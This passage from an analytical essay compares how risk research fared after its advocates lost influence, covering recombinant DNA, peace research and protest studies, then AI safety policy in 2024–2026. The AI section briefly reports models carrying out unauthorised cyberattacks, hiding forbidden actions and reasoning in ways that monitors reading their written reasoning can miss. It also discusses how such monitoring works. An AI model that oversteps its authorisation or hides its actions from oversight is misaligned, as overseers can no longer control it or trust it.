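The British regulations seem to have made more difference to what came afterwards. GMAG's successor, the Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, belonged to the Health and Safety Commission, which was responsible for workplace safety. Brooke mentioned the growth of large-scale industrial processes as a reason for reconsidering the old arrangements. The new committee could also advise the ministries of health, environment, agriculture and industry. Stewart reported in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* that the committee and the safety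 regulator later proposed requiring scientists to get permission for experiments. The American guidelines still did not bind companies without NIH money, so when their bills failed, the campaigners probably lost oversight of industry more than strict rules for university laboratories.

### Peace research with public money

Around the 1960s, European governments began to support peace research institutes in cities including Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and Hamburg. Like the American university centres, these institutes went through the decline of the mass peace movement in the 1980s and then the end of the Cold War, and they continued to operate. By the late 1990s, European programmes tended to have their own staff and enough money for ongoing work, while many North American programmes did not.

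Since both groups experienced the same events, the difference between them probably had a lot to do with who funded them. A foundation's board can change its priorities at any time, but a government has to justify closing an institute it has supported for decades. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of funding, though, because peace research also had more academic prestige in Europe, and its political allies there may have kept more influence.

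Public money didn't protect similar work in the United States when the government changed. Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984, and for years it gave universities little beyond doctoral fellowships. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of its staff, although the institute was legally independent. The administration also ended Minerva, a Pentagon programme that had funded social science at universities since 2008, with a budget of $46.8 million in 2024.

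### Does protest move budgets?

It is easy to read a cause into a few histories. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, used statistics instead to study three American movements between 1975 and 1995: the ecology movement, the movement against nuclear power and the peace movement. He counted the demonstrations, blockades and other protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. He then measured how much five things changed in the following year:

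- EPA's share of federal spending
- the share of state spending that went to environmental protection
- nuclear power's share of electricity production
- the number of construction permits for nuclear plants
- defence's share of federal spending

Giugni found no evidence that protest succeeded by itself. The only statistically significant result was that defence spending grew faster after years with more peace protests, and Reagan's military build-up may have caused both. He also found no sign that protests worked by first winning over politicians or the public. Politicians made more statements in favour of peace after peace protests, but these statements had no measurable effect on defence spending.

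Protest seemed to matter only in combination with other kinds of support. The EPA's share of spending grew more after years when ecology protests coincided with supportive statements from politicians. The standardised coefficient was 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 is roughly a perfect one), and it rose to 0.66 when Giugni included favourable public opinion. Nuclear power grew more slowly after years that combined protest with public opposition to new plants. No combination helped the peace movement. Giugni suggests that in foreign policy, governments have less freedom to change course and are more protective of the state's core interests.

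These results are fragile, as Giugni acknowledges. He had about 20 yearly observations, or only 16 for most of the tests that included public opinion, and he did not control for other influences. He also did not separate the effect of each combination from the effects of its parts, so the apparent effect of protests and allies together might come from the allies alone. His tables contain 51 coefficients, and 13 of them pass the loosest test of significance he used, when about five would pass by chance. Four of the 13 went against what the movement wanted.

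*The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) reanalysed data from the United States, Italy and Switzerland. It divided the years into 30 periods, looked for combinations of conditions that occurred together with policy change, and largely confirmed the earlier findings. But a simple count of its data gives little reason to think that protest matters much. Policy moved the way a movement wanted after 5 of the 14 periods of high protest and 6 of the 16 periods of low protest. For the American peace movement, it did so after all three periods of low protest and neither of the two periods of high protest, as one would expect if defence spending depends mostly on wars and international tension.

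Policy can also affect protest. In Giugni's counts, ecology protests increased under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, then fell under Clinton to their lowest level since the 1970s. A reviewer of Giugni's earlier book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, points out that whatever provokes a movement may also change public opinion and put pressure on institutions, so policy might have changed without the protests.

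None of these studies measured research. EPA's total budget is a poor measure of its research funding, which can fall much faster than the total, as it did under Gorsuch. Defence spending is an even worse measure of grants for seismology. Still, if protest works mainly through political allies, researchers may not lose much when protests end if those allies stay in office, as Markey and Hatfield did after the freeze campaign.

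### Do radical campaigners help moderate experts?

Losing campaigners might even help researchers if the public had been judging the two groups together. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, could discredit everyone who supports the cause or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose goals and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 points if the first group had used radical tactics and 69.3 if it had not. A similar experiment on animal rights also found a small benefit from radical tactics, but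 radical goals made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues note that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *The radical flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2023) found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment, but in an American one they only reduced support for themselves. Among 1,407 Austrian adults, moderates benefited only if they distanced themselves from the radicals. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the British public before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but other events could have contributed to such a small change.

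Few of these studies looked at money, and the historical study that did was about civil rights. Herbert Haines examined the outside income of seven American organisations between 1952 and 1970 and concluded that the rise of radical groups had brought donations to the moderate ones. Morgan (1990) notes in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that Haines had to estimate or do without 46 per cent of the income figures.

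Many advocates in the three cases were scientists themselves, so their campaigning might have damaged their colleagues' credibility. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) tested this with more than 2,800 American adults, who read about a protest against offshore drilling. Euronews (2025) reported that scientists' involvement did not change support for drilling or trust in environmental science. In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists’ Activism*, however, participants thought a climate scientist who took part in civil disobedience was less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted the scientist's field less. A Dutch experiment by van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, found the opposite, but its text was about planting more greenery in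 gardens, which few people find controversial.

Radical flanks probably had only a small effect on the research in the three cases. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics helped the moderates, but radical goals did not. Science for the People had radical goals but wrote open letters, and the freeze campaign relied mainly on ballots and legal marches.

### When patients lobby for research

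Medical research allows a more direct test of whether advocates bring in money, because researchers can compare federal spending on many diseases over time. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied 53 diseases over 19 years in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*. On average, a disease received $25,000 more in research support in the year after its advocates spent an extra $1,000 on lobbying, according to The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013). The article also warns that cause and effect are impossible to separate. Advocates may lobby hardest when they already expect Congress to be generous.

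In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat examined 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They concluded that lobbying helped to increase new NIH funding for rare diseases by 3 to 15 per cent a year, according to a *Nature* article quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014).

Advocates can apparently raise research budgets, so a field that loses them may well receive less money. But the effect depends on the political climate. Best (2019) found in *Budget Battles* that disease campaigns were most successful when NIH's whole budget was growing. Even a 15 per cent increase is small compared with Reagan's cut to EPA's research.

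Disease campaigns differ from campaigns about risk in two ways. Hardly anyone opposes fighting a disease, whereas companies and governments often have strong reasons to oppose limits on a technology or a weapon. Patients' groups also ask for research directly, while the critics of recombinant DNA in 1977 mostly wanted a moratorium, a different regulator or a public debate, rather than a permanent budget for biosafety experiments. Biosafety researchers had therefore never really had a lobby for their own funding, even before the critics lost.

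A field that keeps its advocates can still lose some of its questions. Best suggested that campaigns had drawn attention away from diseases such as liver cancer by presenting patients as blameless victims. Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy*, an article on Best's later book, adds that most disease campaigns, with the exception of HIV/AIDS, choose narrow categories and avoid controversial goals.

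### Which programmes survived?

If advocates are only part of the explanation, how a programme was set up may matter more. The table compares six programmes on the four signs of institutionalisation.

| Programme | Mandate | Budget | Posts | Obliged user | What survived in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA risk assessment | None in law | No separate budget | NIH virologists with other work to do | The RAC, until it lifted most restrictions | The published results |
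| Biosafety committees | Condition of NIH grants | Each institution pays | Mostly part-time members | Scientists who need approval | Committees across the country |
| Test-ban seismology | Testing treaties, one not in force | Mostly governments | Permanent staff of the monitoring network | Governments watching for foreign tests | The network and an active research field |
| University arms control centres | None | Foundation grants and some endowments | Few permanent posts | None | Centres at Harvard, Cornell and elsewhere, with fewer funders |
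| ORD | A 1981 law | Annual vote of Congress | 1,540 in early 2025 | EPA's regulators | A smaller successor, and scientists in other EPA offices |
| Chemical risk assessment | Several pollution laws, but none for IRIS | Part of EPA's budget | EPA toxicologists | Regulators who must defend limits in court | The method, spread across regulatory offices |

If ORD and the recombinant DNA programme count as ended and the other four cases as survivors, a legal or binding mandate predicts the outcome in four of the six cases. The exceptions are ORD, which closed despite the 1981 law, and the arms control centres, which survived without a mandate. A protected budget also predicts four outcomes, if endowments and governments' payments to the monitoring network count as protected. Permanent posts predict between three and five, depending on whether part-time committee members and the few posts at arms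 control centres are counted.

Whether the research had an obliged user predicts only three of the six outcomes, which is surprising given how useful such users seemed in the individual histories. It predicts five if we count only users who had to keep asking the question and couldn't get the answer from anyone else. This definition excludes the RAC, which could stop asking about K-12 once it had lifted the restrictions. It also excludes EPA's regulators, who still needed scientific evidence, because the agency could move scientists into their offices and close ORD. The exception is the arms control centres, which had endowments and host universities to keep them going.

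However, the stricter definition comes from these six cases, so they can't also confirm it. Even without any adjustment, a good score could easily be luck. If a coin toss decided whether each feature matched each outcome, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the four features fitted five or more cases. The scores also depend on what counts as survival. Counting ORD's smaller successor as a survivor would improve the scores for mandates, posts and users, and worsen the score for budgets.

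The cases are not a fair sample either. Two belong to EPA and two grew out of the same NIH guidelines, so the cases are not all independent. They are also well known, because they lasted a long time or ended in a public fight, while historians rarely study programmes that quietly ran out of money. A better test would be to take every risk research programme that governments and foundations began in a given decade, record how each was organised at the time, and check which were still working 20 years later.

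## How far does the comparison apply to AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm, because people misuse them or developers lose control of them, and of how to prevent it. Its institutions are too young for a 20-year test, but its advocates lost several political fights in 2024 and 2025 and regained some influence in 2026, so there is already a little evidence on whether the research rose and fell with their influence.

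Advocates of AI safety had early success. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, recounts that politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts could add their warnings. He credits such meetings with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found an AI Safety Institute and host an international summit.

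### What advocates lost in 2024 and 2025

California has most of the world's leading AI companies, so a state law could have reached much of the industry. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if those models did harm or threatened public safety.

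Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for risky purposes. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He therefore rejected the advocates' law but asked for more of the researchers' work. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

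The federal defeat was quicker. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* records. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed that aim. Advocates had secured these measures through an executive order, so the next president could start dismantling them without Congress.

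### Two institutes get new names

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. He also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse of AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

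Critics thought more was changing. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who thought the government was pivoting from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* expresses concern about a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, because the models had security weaknesses of their own.

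The harder questions about loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. Ten days after the renaming, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers told Parliament that some risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with such risks.

Its budget held up too. In June 2025 the government's spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT, the science ministry that then ran it, planned to spend £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That was a cut of 9 per cent in cash, and more after inflation, but it gave the institute four years' notice of its funding, which few arms control researchers ever had.

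The American institute's remit changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither government announced job cuts along with the new name. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, assess rival countries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

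It is hard to demonstrate whether a future model would resist human control before somebody builds it, so this wording gives evaluators a reason not to investigate the question. Lutnick did ask for research on covert, malicious behaviour, but in adversaries' systems. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

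But the preference for demonstrable risks may be older than the Trump administration. In a 2024 veto message, Newsom used the word "demonstrable" to describe the risks the institute was working on under Biden. One word is thin evidence, but it suggests that some of the narrowing came from the limits of what testers could show in a laboratory, as well as from the change of government.

### How influence returned in 2026

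On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and AI systems could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them.

The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down, which no company or country could safely use alone. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow development down, which went further than the actual request.

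The letter differed from most employee protests because some of the bosses signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

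The Trump administration had already moved towards testing models before release. In June it called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days early. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release details, so outside researchers cannot easily tell which dangers the government is testing for.

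Congress has been slower. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who wants stricter regulation, describes it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would override so many state laws that he doubts it is better than no law. A similar dispute helped to stop the recombinant DNA bills in 1978.

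In Britain, the revival brought the AI Security Institute more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October, equal to half its planned budget for the four years to 2030. The institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

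Campaigners can take only part of the credit for all this. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* attributes the pressure on governments to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. The British institute had also secured most of its money in 2025, when advocates were weak. So far its budget has followed ministers' worries about security more closely than the safety campaign's influence.

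### Should advocates build a mass movement?

The defeats of 2025 started an argument about strategy. Leicht thought advocates' old method of briefing politicians had stopped working, because politicians now believed they understood AI, and they could easily look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Safety policy was associated closely enough with the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but the party had not adopted it as a cause. It was also too costly to pass quietly with support from both parties.

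Leicht warned advocates against simply renaming safety "security", since politicians would recognise the same people with the same proposals. That may be true of lobbyists, but the change of name does not seem to have hurt Britain's AI Security Institute, though in that case the government chose the name.

Some advocates wanted to organise the public instead. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that this would do more harm than good, for several reasons:

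- **Outdated demands:** A mass movement needs a simple, stable goal, but useful AI policies keep changing. A campaign to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would soon have been asking for something unworkable.
- **Capture:** Most recruits would care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and might take the movement over.
- **Lost credibility:** In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks public opposition to the ban counted because it looked spontaneous, and organised funding would make such opposition easier to dismiss.
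- **Guilt by association:** Opponents would blame researchers and policy groups for whatever the protesters did, especially if they shared funders.

Leicht preferred narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images.

Protest organisers think that working quietly with companies and officials carries risks too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners had learned not to let industry set the narrative. He said that a pause was popular and that PauseAI's job was to turn that support into action, but he also wanted to avoid the partisan divide that had developed over climate change.

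Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, drew a different lesson from environmentalism. Climate groups use many tactics, from lawful local campaigns to blocking roads, but can still work together because they all want to slow global warming. AI's critics have no such shared goal. Screenwriters want to protect their jobs, and neighbours of a planned data centre want to stop it being built, so research on controlling advanced AI would not necessarily benefit either group. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that people who understood the problem poorly would overwhelm a broad alliance.

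Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, found encouragement in the British campaign against slavery, which succeeded against a practice deeply embedded in the economy. However, 20 years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, and abolishing slavery itself took about three decades more. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years would need to succeed much faster.

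The Austrian study of radical flanks supports part of Leicht's case, because moderates there benefited only by keeping their distance from the radicals. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could do this, because they often share donors. He also reports that Trump officials were watching where safety groups got their money and dismissing advice linked to the main funders. If so, a researcher could lose access to government because of a protest someone else organised.

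The events of 2026 did not settle the argument. Attention rose without a mass movement, after incidents in testing and warnings from inside the companies. Leicht had worried that AI might seem safe until a disaster, leaving politicians with no earlier warning, but they have now had some. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools for pacing AI instead of a particular limit, so its supporters are not tied to a demand that could soon be out of date. But a government could claim to have met this request while doing very little.

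### A narrowing that politics does not explain

If researchers drop difficult questions because their political advocates are weak, they should be freer to pursue them when political interest is high. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, instead moved away from a difficult aim while political interest was high. Its main aim used to be to understand those workings fully by breaking a model into understandable parts and describing how they interact.

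On 3 December 2026, after months of political attention to AI safety, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving easier.

There were also practical reasons to hurry. Developers often look for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers may therefore need to inspect a model's internal activity to learn what it is doing. Anthropic also wanted help finding out why its models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks or tried to hide forbidden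 actions.

The team had stopped asking how the whole model works and was asking an easier question, whether it is misbehaving and why. A shortage of advocates can't explain the change, because Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer.

The timing at Google DeepMind also suggests that politics was not the main cause. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on 1 December 2025, describes a similar change by their team over the previous year, when advocates' influence was at its lowest. The team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving problems that bore directly on safety, and measured its progress by experiment. Two teams made much the same choice in opposite political conditions, which suggests that technical difficulty and their employers' needs mattered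 more than politics.

Political attention may even have contributed to the change at Anthropic. Lindsey mentions a growing need to explain clearly to the public why models misbehave. Alarmed people want to know what went wrong last month, and a team answering them has less time for a theory that might take ten years. Toxicologists likewise had less time for theory when EPA regulators needed a number for each chemical.

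Other researchers are still working on the larger question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that whole networks may be far easier to understand than researchers feared. Many had concluded that a network packs unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that this mixing came mostly from fixable problems in the design of early networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model had been easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in its being right. Still, Anthropic's team may have turned away from the question just as it was becoming easier to answer.

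### Companies pay for the research and use it

Governments and foundations paid for most of the research in the historical cases. In AI safety, the companies that build the technology also employ many of the leading researchers and use their results. This gives some of the research a protection that EPA's scientists lacked. Trump revoked Biden's order and renamed a federal institute, but neither decision closed a team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

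But a company can close a team without waiting for an election. OpenAI created a Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and dissolved it in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. A 2025 survey of the field by Arb Research found many other safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment.

Companies also attract researchers from elsewhere. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one such move. At Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, Joe Carlsmith had led a team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He went to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Both jobs address serious safety questions, but the second is much closer to a product. One case can't establish a trend, but it shows how a researcher can leave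 a broad question for a narrower one without political pressure.

Even public research is coming to rely on the companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits help scientists who need the models, but they can't pay salaries or support studies that don't use the models. A lab that depends on such gifts may also hesitate to criticise the donors, as some nuclear policy analysts admitted they did.

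### The technology changes within months, and the danger may grow

The biologists who tested *E. coli* K-12 in the 1970s were studying a strain that would hardly change before they published. AI researchers study systems that change faster. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The result of a safety test can therefore be correct for one model but misleading about its successor, so researchers may have to answer the same question again for each new model.

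This makes a long political defeat more damaging. A small group of nuclear physicists could preserve an idea such as nuclear archaeology for decades, because old reactors do not change much. AI researchers who lost their funding and their access to new models could keep their theories, but their experiments would soon be out of date. But politics has also moved quickly. Less than two years passed between the veto of SB 1047 and *Pacing the Frontier*, so the researchers had much less time to lose their jobs or forget their original questions.

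Whether the danger is growing or shrinking may matter even more. Recombinant DNA and nuclear war both came to seem less threatening, but *Pacing the Frontier* predicts that the risk from AI will increase as companies automate more of their research. If that is right, each more capable model could revive political interest and give researchers another chance at funding. But questions they had set aside might then become urgent before anyone had time to answer them.

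An expectation of growing danger can be wrong, as it largely was for recombinant DNA research with E. coli K-12. There is already more evidence for concern about AI than the biologists had for theirs in 1974, because models have taken harmful actions outside their developers' control. Climate change is a closer comparison, since that danger has grown along with the evidence for it. The Trump administration still dismissed the people writing the national climate assessment in 2025.
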